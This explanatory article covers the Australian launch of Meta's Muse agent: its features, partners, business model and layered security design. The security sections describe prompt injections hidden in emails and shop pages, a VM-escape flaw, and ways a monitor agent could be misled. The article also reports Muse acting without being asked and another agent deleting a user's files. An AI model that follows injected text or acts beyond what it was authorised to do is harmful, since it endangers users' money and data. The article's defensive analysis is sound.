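# Meta's Muse AI Agent in Australia: The November 2026 Launch, Its Local Partners and the Dispute over Privacy and Purchases

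## What Muse is and what arrived in Australia on 18 November 2026

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent is software that answers questions and also takes actions for a person, such as sending an email, filling in a form or buying something. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to interpret and write language. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and opened it to adults in Australia on 18 November, along with nine local partner businesses that are connecting to the agent in stages. Meta presents Muse as safe, private and under its user's control. Australian experts and the national consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), have warned about personal data and about software spending money.

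### A restaurant booking, done twice

Booking a dinner shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. Suppose a woman in Brisbane wants a table for six on Friday night, close to her office, at a restaurant that can feed a vegan friend. A chatbot would give her text, such as a few restaurants with addresses, and perhaps a line about each menu or a draft invitation. She still has to check the restaurants' websites until she finds a free table at seven, enter her name and phone number, put the dinner in her calendar and message five people. If the chatbot was wrong about a menu, she has probably lost a few minutes.

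Muse, given the same request, can do most of those steps itself. It checks her calendar, if she has allowed that, then opens a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud and fills in the restaurant's booking form. If there is no table, it can keep looking after she closes the app. When it finds one, it asks for her approval before booking. It can then write the invitations, taking into account that one friend is vegan, which she mentioned some weeks ago. Mistakes are now more serious, because they can leave her with a booking at the wrong restaurant or a deposit charged to her card.

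The dinner is invented, but the abilities come from Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026). Whether Muse would ask before booking a free table is less certain than the example suggests. Meta's examples of sensitive actions that need the user's approval are emails and purchases, and a free reservation is neither. However, Meta's App Store listing also promised approval for booking dinners, according to iPhone in Canada (2026), a Canadian Apple news site.

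Muse reads from and acts in outside services through links called connectors. Users can connect email, calendars, payments, shopping, health and fitness apps, smart-home tools, music, dining and events, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Meta Launches Muse Personal AI Agent in the US*. Some connectors are built into Muse. Others use a service's public API, which lets outside software work with that service. For the rest, Muse uses the service's website in its browser, as a person would.

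A permission is a standing setting that controls what Muse may read or do in a connected service until the user changes it. For example, a user can allow Muse to read email but not send it, or to do both. An approval is the user's consent to one specific action, which Muse requests just before acting. Someone who has given Muse permission to send email should therefore still see a request before an email goes out. The distinction matters because people forget settings, so a permission granted months ago is weaker evidence of what a user wants today than approval of a purchase shown on the screen.

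### Larger jobs

Meta pitches Muse for more than errands. The user states a goal, and Muse makes a plan, helps coordinate the user's time and resources, and then carries on with the work on its own. It can also negotiate on the user's behalf. The examples in the launch announcement include selling a car for more, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan as the rest of the user's life changes. Meta chose these examples to promote the product, and it is much harder to show that Muse got a better price for a car than that it booked a table.

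Muse runs on a cloud computer rather than the user's phone, so it can keep working when the app is closed. Meta gives each user's agent a separate computer, the Muse Secure VM, where a second agent called Sentinel checks what Muse tries to do. According to iPhone in Canada, that computer has a browser, a file system and a terminal for typed commands. Muse contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval. Meta also says Muse will write its own code if a task needs a tool that does not yet exist. Kannan, writing for the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau, called this the most ambitious of Meta's claims about Muse.

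Muse also stores details from past conversations and makes suggestions without a prompt. It can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or suggest a dinner party menu that accounts for what the guests cannot eat. Users can tell it to forget specific things. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explained that the interface looks like a thread of text messages. Users can name their agent, create an avatar for it, change how it communicates and watch its browser as it works.

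### Other products with the Muse name

Meta uses the name Muse for a family of products, which causes some of the confusion around the agent. Muse Spark is the language model that runs the agent. Meta unveiled it on 8 April 2026 as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research unit it had set up the year before (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). An update, Muse Spark 1.3, came out on 2 September, six days before the agent. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios in an interview that the update's improvements would help with personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

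Muse Spark may no longer be the only model behind the agent. On 12 October Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger series that can handle longer and more complex tasks, some lasting days, according to *Meta launches advanced Muse Wonder AI models* (Hutchinson, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, Meta said it planned to bring the series to the agent soon, starting with subscribers. Paying users could therefore have had a different model from free users when the agent launched in Australia five weeks later.

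Muse Image is an image generator that Meta released in July 2026 inside Meta AI, its chatbot. It caused a dispute in Australia before the agent existed. One feature let people generate pictures by mentioning a public Instagram account, and Meta had opted those accounts in automatically. Allegra Spender, an independent federal MP, objected publicly. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that Meta withdrew the feature within days and conceded that it had "missed the mark". The dispute was about photographs, not an agent acting in people's accounts, but it may be how some Australians first heard the name Muse. Meta lists Muse Image for developers alongside Muse Spark 1.3, a model named Muse Glimmer, a transcription model and a coding product.

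### From the United States to Australia

Meta released the agent country by country. At first only US residents aged 18 and over could use it, and Kannan, who tried to log in from Malaysia in September, got a message that the service was not available there. Canada followed on 18 September, ten days after the American launch. That afternoon Meta posted on X, "Made it to Canada. Where to next?" (quoted in Blake, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). Muse was available in Singapore by 28 October, when Hutchinson (2026) reported it in *Meta’s Muse AI agents are now available to users in Singapore*.

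Muse launched in Australia on 18 November, ten weeks after the United States, and in the United Kingdom on 24 November (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). Meta announced the European Union launch on 7 December, and its suggested uses included a ski weekend in the French Alps and gifts from Berlin's Christmas markets (Meta, 2026, *Meet Muse*). In three months, Muse expanded from one country to most of the rich English-speaking world and the EU.

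The best public figure for Muse's use predates the Australian launch. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy" (October 2026). The figure doesn't show how many of those people came back, connected their email or let Muse spend money. Some evidently did let it spend, because according to a Fortune headline, Zuckerberg said demand had forced him to get Stripe, the payments company behind Muse's checkout, to raise credit limits.

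### Terms for Australian users

Muse in Australia is for adults only. In the United States, it launched on iPhones, Android phones and the website muse.ai, and people could also message it in WhatsApp. The British launch covered the same platforms, so Australians probably have the same choice. The Canadian launch makes this less certain. Meta sent Canadians to its website to download Muse, and Apple's Canadian App Store still did not list it on 5 November, seven weeks after the launch there, as Blake (2026) noted in *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet*.

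Features also reach countries at different times. On 5 November, less than two weeks before the Australian launch, Meta began adding spoken conversation to Muse on mobile, the web and Mac computers. Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* suggests using it to talk through a trip plan, rehearse for an interview or give Muse a job while out on a walk. The rollout started in the US, so Australians who signed up on the first day may not have been able to talk to Muse aloud.

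Meta also launched a Mac app for Muse and added more connectors in September, according to *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta added Muse to a sidebar in Google's Chrome browser in the week of the Australian launch.

Muse has a free tier and two paid plans. In the United States, the paid plans are Power, at US$20 a month, and Maximum, at US$100 a month, both for people who use the agent heavily. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* gave Australian readers the same US-dollar figures, which it took from Reuters. These are American prices, so the amount on the checkout screen is a better guide for Australians thinking of subscribing. The subscription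 covers only the use of Muse, and users pay separately for anything it buys.

### Why Meta wants an agent

Meta needs products to show for its heavy spending on AI. It has spent billions of dollars staffing and equipping Meta Superintelligence Labs alone, and Kahn treated Muse Spark as an early test of whether that spending would pay off. Meta also faces close competition. Axios pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements in the week Muse Spark 1.3 came out.

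Meta has an audience that most rivals lack. Its services have 3.9 billion users, according to Krištopaitytė (2026) in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*. Ten million Muse accounts equal roughly a quarter of one per cent of that, which suggests how much room Meta sees for growth. Letting people message Muse in WhatsApp therefore makes sense, because they already have the app open. Zuckerberg has predicted that billions of people will have a personal agent within five years, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. Wang described the long-term aim as "personal superintelligence", by which Meta means very capable AI that helps individuals with their own goals.

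It is less clear how Muse will make money. Meta's main business is advertising, but Muse carries no ads, and the company says it does not share users' conversations with the agent, or the data on the agent's computer, with its ad systems. Meta could in principle change one of these commitments and keep the other. Subscriptions bring in some revenue, but Wang described them to Axios as a way to help cover the computing costs of heavy users. A rough calculation suggests they may not be enough. If one in ten of the 10 million account holders paid US$20 a month, Meta would take in US$240 million a year, against an investment in the billions and the cost of running nine million free agents.

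Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring commerce opportunities that could generate additional revenue, without settling on a form. One obvious possibility is a commission from shops on what Muse buys, though Meta has announced no such arrangement. With a commission, Meta would earn more when Muse bought more and would have a stake in which shop Muse picked. A user who asks Muse to find the best price therefore has an interest in knowing whether anyone pays Meta for the answer.

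## Meta's case: how Muse is built to keep the user in control

An agent's usefulness depends on the access people give it. Muse cannot find a free evening unless it can read the user's calendar, or buy a gift without a way to pay. As SiliconANGLE pointed out, Meta is therefore asking for far more information than it can get from Facebook and Instagram. Meta could make Muse safer by refusing most of that access, but Muse would then be little more than a chatbot.

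Meta could also rely on the language model to behave well. It did train the model to recognise prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's last ten invoices to a stranger. The model receives both the user's request and the email as text, so it can mistake the attacker's words for the user's.

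Meta does not claim that training solves this. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, the technical account that Meta recommends in its launch announcement, Sheasha (2026) writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and will sometimes come under attack, however strong its model. Sheasha, a software engineer and vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, says Meta therefore designed the system assuming that someone may be attacking the agent, and tried to limit the damage. This is the best part of Meta's case because users do not have to believe that Muse will always behave well if the barriers around it hold when it doesn't.

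Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026, and for the first time gave software access to their inboxes, calendars and a command line and let it run unattended. Sheasha concedes that this "didn't always work out as planned". Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, had a worse experience with a different agent, OpenClaw, which according to Axios deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

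Meta publicly describes Muse as designed to keep users in control. The National (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told people they choose which services Muse can use and can disconnect them whenever they like. Most of the engineering, however, deals with what Muse does once it has access to those services.

### The separate machine

Each user has a Muse Secure VM, a virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer but may share physical hardware with others. It runs Linux and holds the user's data and the credentials for every connected service. The user's phone or browser connects directly to it.

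The separation protects users from one another. If thousands of agents shared a machine, an attacker who took over one of them might read everyone's files. With separate machines, the attacker should reach only one person's. This protection depends on the barrier working perfectly, and Meta was still repairing it at a late stage. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported a flaw that could have let a user into sensitive internal Meta databases.

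A second barrier divides each machine into what Sheasha describes as two isolated security domains. Muse works in one, where it opens web pages, reads emails and runs programs, any of which could be hostile. The other holds the more sensitive data and the security software.

The workshop is a container, a closed environment with its own file system, which Meta creates with a Linux tool named systemd-nspawn. Linux has an administrator account, root, that can normally change anything on a computer. Muse can have root powers inside its container, but outside it that account has only an ordinary user's rights. An attacker who gained full control of the container would therefore still not control the rest of the machine.

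Meta also removes some of the tools an attacker might use to escape the container. Programs inside it cannot use io_uring, a fast way of reading and writing data that has a history of security flaws. They also lack the Linux privilege to inspect other running programs, so Muse should be unable to read a password from another program's memory. They lack the privilege to reconfigure the network too, which should make it harder for Muse to send traffic around the checks.

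One of the services outside the container is hatch-safety, named after Hatch, Meta's internal name for Muse. It uses separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check the main language model's input and output for prompt injection and other threats. An email that fools Muse would also have to get past these checks.

The weakness of this layout is that the agent runs on the same machine as the credentials and the guards that protect against it. An attacker who broke out of the container could threaten both at once. The machine also sends Meta limited data to run the language model and to report on how the system is working.

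### Passwords that Muse can use but not see

Meta puts passwords and payment details in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. In its launch announcement, Meta promises the same for passwords that people type into Muse's browser themselves. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes the method as surrogate tokens and encrypted vaults. Muse presents a token in place of the real credential, which a service outside Muse's reach then supplies.

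A web page that tricks Muse into revealing all the information it has still cannot steal a password that Muse never had. Withholding passwords is safer than instructing Muse to keep them secret, because a clever enough message might cause a language model to ignore the instruction.

However, hiding a password does not prevent misuse of the account it opens. Once Muse is logged in to a shop, it can act there without having seen the password, and if it is tricked, it could order the wrong thing or change a delivery address. *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026) points out that Muse's browsing counts as the user's own activity, so the shop might not notice anything odd. A separate safeguard therefore has to check Muse's actions.

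### Sentinel: allow, block or ask

Meta runs a second agent, Sentinel, on the same machine as Muse but outside the container, and routes all of Muse's contact with the outside world through it. Muse can propose an action but cannot override Sentinel's decision. According to Axios, Sentinel can allow the action, block it or send it to the user for approval.

Suppose a user has let Muse read her email but not send it. If she asks what time her flight leaves, Sentinel should allow Muse to fetch the airline's message. If a hidden instruction in that message then leads Muse to try to forward her passport scan, Sentinel should block the attempt, because she never gave permission to send. If she had given that permission, Sentinel should stop and ask her whether to email the scan to a stranger, and she would presumably refuse.

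The separation matters most in the last case, because an agent that is already following a false instruction is bad at detecting the error. Sentinel, which has not been doing the task, can compare the proposed action with what the user has allowed.

Sentinel, which Meta calls an "agent", is also software that makes judgements. If it relies on a language model, carefully written text might mislead it too. It controls what leaves the machine, so it may do little about harm inside the machine, such as Muse overwriting the only copy of a document in the user's workspace. The Next Web still called the whole design "more considered than the usual launch-day assurances", and the basic idea is sound, because an attack or an honest mistake has to get past two systems.

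### Permissions and approvals

Sentinel can enforce only the limits that have been set, and users set many of them through permissions. The most important distinction is between read access, which lets Muse look at information, and write access, which lets it change or send something. Someone who wants a summary of her inbox each morning needs only read access. If she grants nothing more, an attack through her inbox should not be able to make Muse send email in her name.

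Read access is safer than write access but not harmless, because it exposes whatever Muse reads. A person's inbox contains receipts, medical letters and links for resetting passwords.

Users can narrow permissions further, to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios. Someone planning a holiday could let Muse read her calendar for a week, after which the access would end automatically. Permission for a single transaction would likewise end after that purchase, which limits potential losses more than open access to a card would.

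Users must approve sensitive actions in addition to granting Muse permissions. Emails and purchases seem most likely to always need approval, though Meta gives them only as examples of sensitive actions. Whether any other action needs approval depends on whether Meta counts it as sensitive. Posting on Instagram or cancelling an appointment would seem to qualify, since both affect other people and the user may not be able to undo them.

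Once the user has authorised them, Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks such as reading email, checking a calendar and comparing prices without asking again. It is less clear whether a user can authorise purchases in advance, for instance by telling Muse to reorder coffee each month for up to AU$30. Permissions that cover a transaction or a period might seem to allow this, but the promise to check before a purchase suggests that Muse would still ask each time. A cautious user would treat a spending limit as an extra safeguard and still read each approval request.

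Meta has a good reason for not making Muse ask permission for everything. Its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex. A user who sees forty requests a day will probably not read the next one, even if it would empty her account. With fewer requests, users should pay more attention to each. But this approach depends heavily on Meta's judgment of which actions are low-risk, and users will not all agree with it. A calendar entry is trivial for most people, but a wrong one could be serious for someone with a custody hearing.

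Muse reportedly cannot use some accounts, even with the user's permission. In early October these included bank, tax and medical accounts. Meta's launch announcement contains no such list, and it is unconfirmed whether the restrictions will apply to Australian users after 18 November. Australians therefore cannot be sure whether Muse will log in to their bank or to myGov, the federal government's online portal. Even a ban on these accounts would leave much of the same information available to Muse if it can read the user's email, because banks and clinics often send it that way.

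### The record of what Muse has done

Muse often works while nobody is watching, so users need a way to check on it. Meta promises an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. The past entries help users trace a mistake, such as a meeting Muse moved to the wrong day. The planned entries are more useful because users can step in before a mistake happens.

Muse's record of its actions protects only users who read it. The record would also be more reliable if a service outside Muse's container wrote it, since an attacker who controlled the agent might otherwise be able to alter it. The launch announcement doesn't explain which part of the system keeps the record.

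### An illustration: a gift for up to AU$120

This invented purchase shows how the safeguards should work together, based on Meta's descriptions. A woman in Adelaide asks Muse to find her brother a birthday present for up to AU$120. Muse finds a coffee grinder at a small shop that runs on Shopify, a platform many independent retailers use for their online stores. The grinder costs AU$98, plus AU$12 for delivery.

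| Step | What Muse sees | What Sentinel should do | Question to the user | Position in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She makes the request | Her message and anything Muse remembers about her brother | Nothing until Muse contacts an outside service | Perhaps what he likes | Available |
| 2. Muse searches shops | Product pages and prices, including any hidden text | Allow ordinary browsing | None | Available as part of Muse's browser |
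| 3. Muse fills the basket | The grinder, the AU$110 total and the delivery address | Allow, or ask if it treats sharing the address as sensitive | Possibly whether to use this address | Depends on the shop accepting Muse |
| 4. Muse is ready to buy | The final order | Ask, because this is a purchase | Whether to spend AU$110 at this shop | Meta's general rule for Muse |
| 5. Muse pays through Stripe Link | No real card details | Allow the payment she approved | None, unless the order changes | Unconfirmed |
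| 6. The shop confirms the order | The order number and delivery date | Allow Muse to read the confirmation | None | Depends on the shop or a connected inbox |

Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget* reports that Australian adults can use Muse on iPhones and Android phones, on the muse.ai website and in the Mac app.

It is unclear how Muse will handle payments in Australia. Meta's announcement for the United States described Link, Stripe's digital wallet, but it is unconfirmed whether Link's wallet for agents works with Muse there. The same announcement listed Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, as "coming soon", and neither Stripe nor Shopify is among the nine Australian partners. If Muse cannot use Link or Shop Pay in Australia, the woman in Adelaide may have to enter her card details herself at the checkout. That can happen in the United States too.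 PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* describes a launch-week test in which the checkout failed.

Where Link is available, it creates a virtual card number that works for one purchase, up to the amount the user approved. The shop receives this number instead of the user's real one. The number should be useless to criminals who later steal the shop's customer records, and a dishonest shop should be unable to charge it again. Meta's announcement mentions the single use and the hidden card details but not the limit on the amount, so Australians would need to check the limit if Link becomes available to them. The card doesn't help if a product arrives broken, in which case the user would have to rely on refunds and buyer protection.

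If she sets her AU$120 ceiling as a permission for the transaction, Sentinel could refuse any order above it. If she only types it into the conversation, it may be no more than an instruction to Muse, which the agent could misread or a hostile web page could cause it to ignore. Even without such interference, Muse could easily exceed the limit by choosing a AU$119 grinder and overlooking the AU$12 delivery charge.

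The approval request protects her in either case if it shows enough detail. Suppose the shop's page contains hidden text telling agents to add a two-year warranty for AU$9. The order now comes to AU$119, still under her ceiling. She can see the warranty and remove it if the request lists each item, but she will probably approve the order if the request shows only the shop and the total. In its launch announcement, Meta promises the request but does not describe what it contains.

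### What Meta has documented and what it asserts

Meta has explained the internal barrier in unusual detail for a consumer product. Sheasha names the tool that creates the container and several powers that programs inside it lack. A security engineer can judge whether the design makes sense from this description. Outside researchers can probably also test parts of it, because every account comes with a machine on which Muse runs commands.

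Meta gives less evidence for its claims about how well the system works. Sheasha expects the safeguards to make Muse's mistakes much less frequent and much less damaging, but gives no error rate. The launch announcement says Muse has protections that no other agent provides, but offers no comparison with other agents. Mathrubhumi reported that prompt injection sometimes got past the guardrails in pre-launch tests. On the day Muse launched in Australia, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that the agent had worried some Meta employees by acting without being asked.

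Some of the safeguards are also easier to change than others. The Next Web described Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems as a policy rather than a property of the system. Muse's controls differ in the same way. Its lack of root powers outside its container is built into the system, but the list of sensitive actions is closer to a policy, and Meta could shorten it if users complained about too many requests. Sheasha notes that his account describes Muse at launch and that Meta will make changes as threats change, so Australians who joined ten weeks later may have had a somewhat different system.

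The launch announcement covers passwords, permissions and Sentinel but never mentions prompt injection, the threat that shaped the design, or any other kind of attack. Manic made this omission the subject of his headline. Sheasha treats attacks as a normal part of running an agent. That is more useful to someone deciding whether to connect an inbox, but Meta left it in a technical post that takes 20 minutes to read.

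The launch announcement mentions no outside audit. The outside scrutiny that Sheasha reports came from a bug bounty, which pays researchers who find security flaws and disclose them responsibly. Meta first ran it privately, alongside tests by its own staff and attacks by other AI agents. It opened the programme to everyone on the day of the American launch, with rewards of up to US$300,000. Researchers can earn up to US$130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

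Those sums are large enough to give skilled people a reason to report a flaw rather than sell it. They also suggest that Meta believes such attacks remain possible, or at least wants to know quickly if they are. But a bounty rewards whatever flaws researchers happen to find, while an independent audit would examine the design systematically. If the audit were published, Australians could compare Meta's description of Sentinel with the auditor's.

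## The partners' case: what the Australian connectors do and why businesses joined

Meta's safeguards govern what Muse does inside a service the user has connected, but the businesses that run these services partly determine which ones it can connect to. For the Australian launch, Meta named nine local partners: Canva, Domain, Kogan, MECCA, Officeworks, realestate.com.au, SWEAT, ShopBack and Ticketek. Dynamic Business quoted an executive from each. The statements are promotional, and several describe hopes rather than functions, so they give a clearer picture of why the companies joined than of what their connectors can do.

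### The connectors that Australians share with other countries

Many of the first things an Australian would ask Muse to do don't involve the nine partners. Meta also offers Australians connectors that are not specific to the country. They include Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts, Instagram for saved content, and OpenTable for restaurant reservations. Muse would book the Brisbane dinner for six through OpenTable if the restaurant takes bookings there, and otherwise through the restaurant's own website.

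Users choose most of these connections, but Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user's accounts are in the same Accounts Centre, where Meta groups a person's accounts.

The Shopify connector matters most for shopping. At the start of October, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that Muse would soon be able to place orders at stores that use Shopify. By the Australian launch, Meta was saying that Muse can help find products from Shopify merchants and take the chosen items through checkout once the user approves.

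Meta's list for Australians also includes Stripe Link and Shop Pay, so the woman in Adelaide is more likely to be able to pay for her coffee grinder than the American announcement alone suggested. Meta says every purchase needs approval, which appears to rule out approving a monthly coffee order just once.

Ticketmaster is on the list too, for discovering concerts and sport and for comparing tickets and seats. Meta's description stops short of buying them.

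### What the nine partners add

Meta says the local features will arrive progressively, some of them after launch, but the material reported by Dynamic Business does not give a date for each partner. The article said spoken conversation was live on 18 November, as was Spaces, which builds a custom page, such as a shopping hub, from the user's description. It did not describe any partner's connector as live. The status column below therefore relies on how each executive spoke, which is weak evidence.

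| Partner | What a user could ask for | Can Muse finish the job? | Status in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canva (design software) | A party invitation, a social media image, or a proposal deck made from meeting notes | Apparently yes, since the finished design is the product | Sounds live, unconfirmed |
| Kogan (online retailer) | A comparison of products by specification, features and price | Checkout unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
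| MECCA (beauty retailer) | Help in exploring beauty products | Checkout unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Officeworks (office and school supplies) | Supplies for school, a business or a project | Checkout unconfirmed | Sounds as if it is still to come |
| ShopBack (cashback) | Probably offers from shops that pay cashback | Unconfirmed, including whether Muse can claim the cashback | Sounds live, unconfirmed |
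| Domain (property) | Homes that match the user's needs, and a quick account of a suburb | Finds only, as far as Domain has described it | Sounds live, unconfirmed |
| realestate.com.au (property) | Current listings to buy or rent | Finds only, as far as its owner has described it | Probably live |
| SWEAT (fitness app) | Probably workouts or training programmes | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
| Ticketek (tickets) | Events, and perhaps bookings | Booking is the aim, but unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

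Canva's connector has the clearest use. Muse can already write the text of an invitation, and Canva's tools would turn that text into a finished design. Bryant Lee, who runs Canva's partnerships, also gave the workplace example of turning notes from a customer meeting into a proposal in the company's own style. A bad design does little harm, because the user sees it before anyone else does.

With the shops, it matters more whether Muse can complete a purchase. Suppose a parent in Hobart gives Muse a school's stationery list. If the Officeworks connector only searches for products, Muse can list them with prices, but the parent still has to fill the basket and pay. If it also handles orders, Muse can fill the basket and ask the parent to approve the total, which would save most of the work. Andy Mossop, who is in charge of customers at Officeworks, said the company was "looking forward to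 exploring" how AI could help people discover and access products, which suggests the connector may not handle orders yet.

If a shop's connector lacks a checkout, Muse may still be able to order by using the shop's website in its browser. This is less dependable, as PYMNTS's failed pizza order showed.

People looking for property would mainly want Muse to search, since few would let software sign a lease. Muse could keep checking for a two-bedroom flat under a certain rent and tell the user when one appears. Jonathan Swift of REA Group, which runs realestate.com.au, promised accurate and up-to-date listings. A direct connection does help here, because a renter gains nothing from a listing for a flat that is already taken. Neither property company mentioned the obvious next steps, booking an inspection or sending an enquiry, though Muse could presumably email the property manager through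 Gmail with the user's approval.

SWEAT is the hardest to assess. In the quotation, its chief executive, Damien Mavroudis, talked about the company's own use of AI to improve its service and develop new offerings, but did not say what a member could ask Muse to do. Muse might fit workouts around a member's calendar, which would match Meta's launch example of a training plan that changes with the user's life, but that is a guess.

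Ticketek's chief customer and product officer, Karen Chapple, spoke of fans finding and booking events more easily. Even if booking works, Meta's approval rule could be awkward for the most popular events. Tickets to a big concert can sell out in minutes, so a fan who doesn't see the approval request for a quarter of an hour might miss out on seats.

The nine partners also don't cover everything Meta is advertising. Will Easton, who runs Meta in Australia and New Zealand, pitched Muse as a way to buy the perfect gift and to plan and book a holiday. None of the nine is an airline or a hotel group, and none is mainly a travel company. Singapore's early partners included Agoda, Singapore Airlines and Trip.com, as well as the online marketplaces Lazada and Shopee, and features there also arrived in stages, according to CNA's *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026). Britain got fourteen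 retail and travel partners six days after the Australian launch. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) lists easyJet and the grocers Sainsbury's and Ocado Retail among them.

Muse has no supermarket among its Australian partners. It can turn a saved recipe into a grocery list, but no local partner could deliver the groceries. Australians who want help with flights or food will depend on Muse's browser unless Meta adds partners.

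### Why the businesses say they joined

Of the partners, Kogan argues its case most confidently. Its chief marketing officer, Karl Winther, said that agents such as Muse compare products on specifications, features and price instead of hype, and that "the more people compare, the more customers we win". This makes sense for a retailer that competes on price, because an agent can check twenty websites for a television when a person might give up after two.

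The argument assumes that Muse ignores hype when it reads a product page. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026), written after Muse and OpenAI's rival agents reached Britain, described uncertainty among advertisers about how agents will interpret marketing material. A language model reads the adjectives on a page as well as the price, and it could give them some weight.

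MECCA joined on nearly the opposite theory to Kogan's. Sarah Kearney, its chief loyalty officer, said the partnership was another way to offer "curation, personalisation and expertise". A beauty retailer that sells advice would do badly if agents compared lipsticks only by price and ingredients, so MECCA has reason to want its own connector, through which it might supply advice along with the product. Both companies could be right if Muse adapts to what the user asks for, but an agent that sorts mostly by price would suit Kogan much better.

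ShopBack's reason is more defensive. Justin Lee, its chief product officer, said "the web was built for people to read, not for agents to act on", which makes good information harder for agents to find. An agent could miss a cashback offer, for example. A cashback company typically earns a commission when it sends a buyer to a shop, and passes part of it to the buyer.

Suppose one shop sells headphones for AU$200 with 6% cashback, and another sells them for AU$192 with none. An agent that compares listed prices will choose the second shop, even though the first costs AU$188 after cashback. The buyer would, however, have to pay the full AU$200 first and wait for the cashback. If Muse goes straight to shops without checking for cashback, the buyer ends up AU$4 worse off and ShopBack loses its commission. That becomes a serious problem for ShopBack if agents do more of the shopping.

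Ticketek expects "stronger demand, richer data and more ways to reach audiences" for venues and the people who put on shows. More demand is plausible, because someone who asks Muse what is on this weekend may hear about a play she would not have searched for. The gain is probably larger for half-empty theatres than for stadium concerts that sell out anyway.

The claim about richer data is harder to accept. When a fan browses Ticketek's website herself, the company can see which events she looked at and where she gave up. If Muse searches for her, Ticketek may see only a request for jazz in Melbourne on Saturday, while the reasons for her choice stay in her conversation with Muse. The data would be richer only if Muse passed along more than Ticketek learns from an ordinary visit, and Chapple did not say whether it does.

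Domain and realestate.com.au are direct rivals, and both joined, so neither can expect Muse to give it a lead over the other. But each would have had cause to worry if only its competitor had signed up. Swift and Jason Pellegrino, Domain's president, both talked about serving home-hunters and did not mention this worry, though it seems likely to have played a part. That makes a long partner list weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks.

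### Partners that are also working with Google

At least two of the nine have AI arrangements with one of Meta's competitors. Kogan was among the first retailers in Australia to try Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which lets shoppers buy a single item inside Google Search, its AI Mode or the Gemini app. The Iconic, Adore Beauty, Bunnings and Petbarn also took part in the trial. Kelly (2026) reported it in *The Iconic, Kogan test Google's agentic AI checkout* in June, five months before Muse arrived.

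Winther welcomed that project because customers could research, decide and buy in one conversation. His statement about Muse mentions comparing products but not buying them. He may simply have left buying out of his comment to the press, but the omission is another reason not to assume that Kogan's connector has a checkout.

Ticketek's owner has worked with Google Cloud on Stella, an AI assistant that helps fans find events, according to TEG's *Ticketek Entertainment Group Partners with Google Cloud*. Kogan and Ticketek appear to be preparing to sell through whichever AI agent people use. That is sensible, but it means their participation should count for less as an endorsement of Muse in particular.

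It is also uncertain how soon the extra sales will come. Three days after the American launch, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Mel Silva, Google's managing director for Australia and New Zealand, told advertisers that local research found Australians trust Google more than any other platform to power shopping agents. Silva was promoting Google's product, but a business deciding which platform to focus on would notice the claim.

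This distrust would hurt the partners less than Meta. A person who won't let Muse pay may still use it to search for products, then buy directly from Kogan. Most of the partners' statements are about people finding things, which doesn't require trusting Muse with a card.

### Commercial terms

Dynamic Business's account of the launch, including its quotes from executives, mentions no commercial terms such as a commission on sales, a fee for joining, a place in Muse's results or a right to data about users. The partnerships may involve no money, since Meta needs useful connectors and the businesses want customers. Wang told Axios in September that Meta was exploring commerce as a source of revenue, so any partnerships that are free now may not stay free.

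Kogan's case for joining depends on those terms more than its marketing chief acknowledged. Price comparison favours a cheap shop only if the comparison is neutral. If shops could pay for a better position, an expensive shop could appear ahead of a cheaper one, as already happens with advertisements in search results. A commission that did not affect ranking would be less of a problem, but shops would have to absorb it or raise their prices.

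ShopBack complicates this further because its business already runs on commissions. Muse could use cashback to find users the lowest final price, but it could also favour shops that offer cashback over cheaper ones that don't, and users would have trouble noticing without repeating the search themselves. The simplest protection would be for Muse to show the price before and after cashback and disclose who earns a commission.

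### Whether a connector gives a shop an advantage

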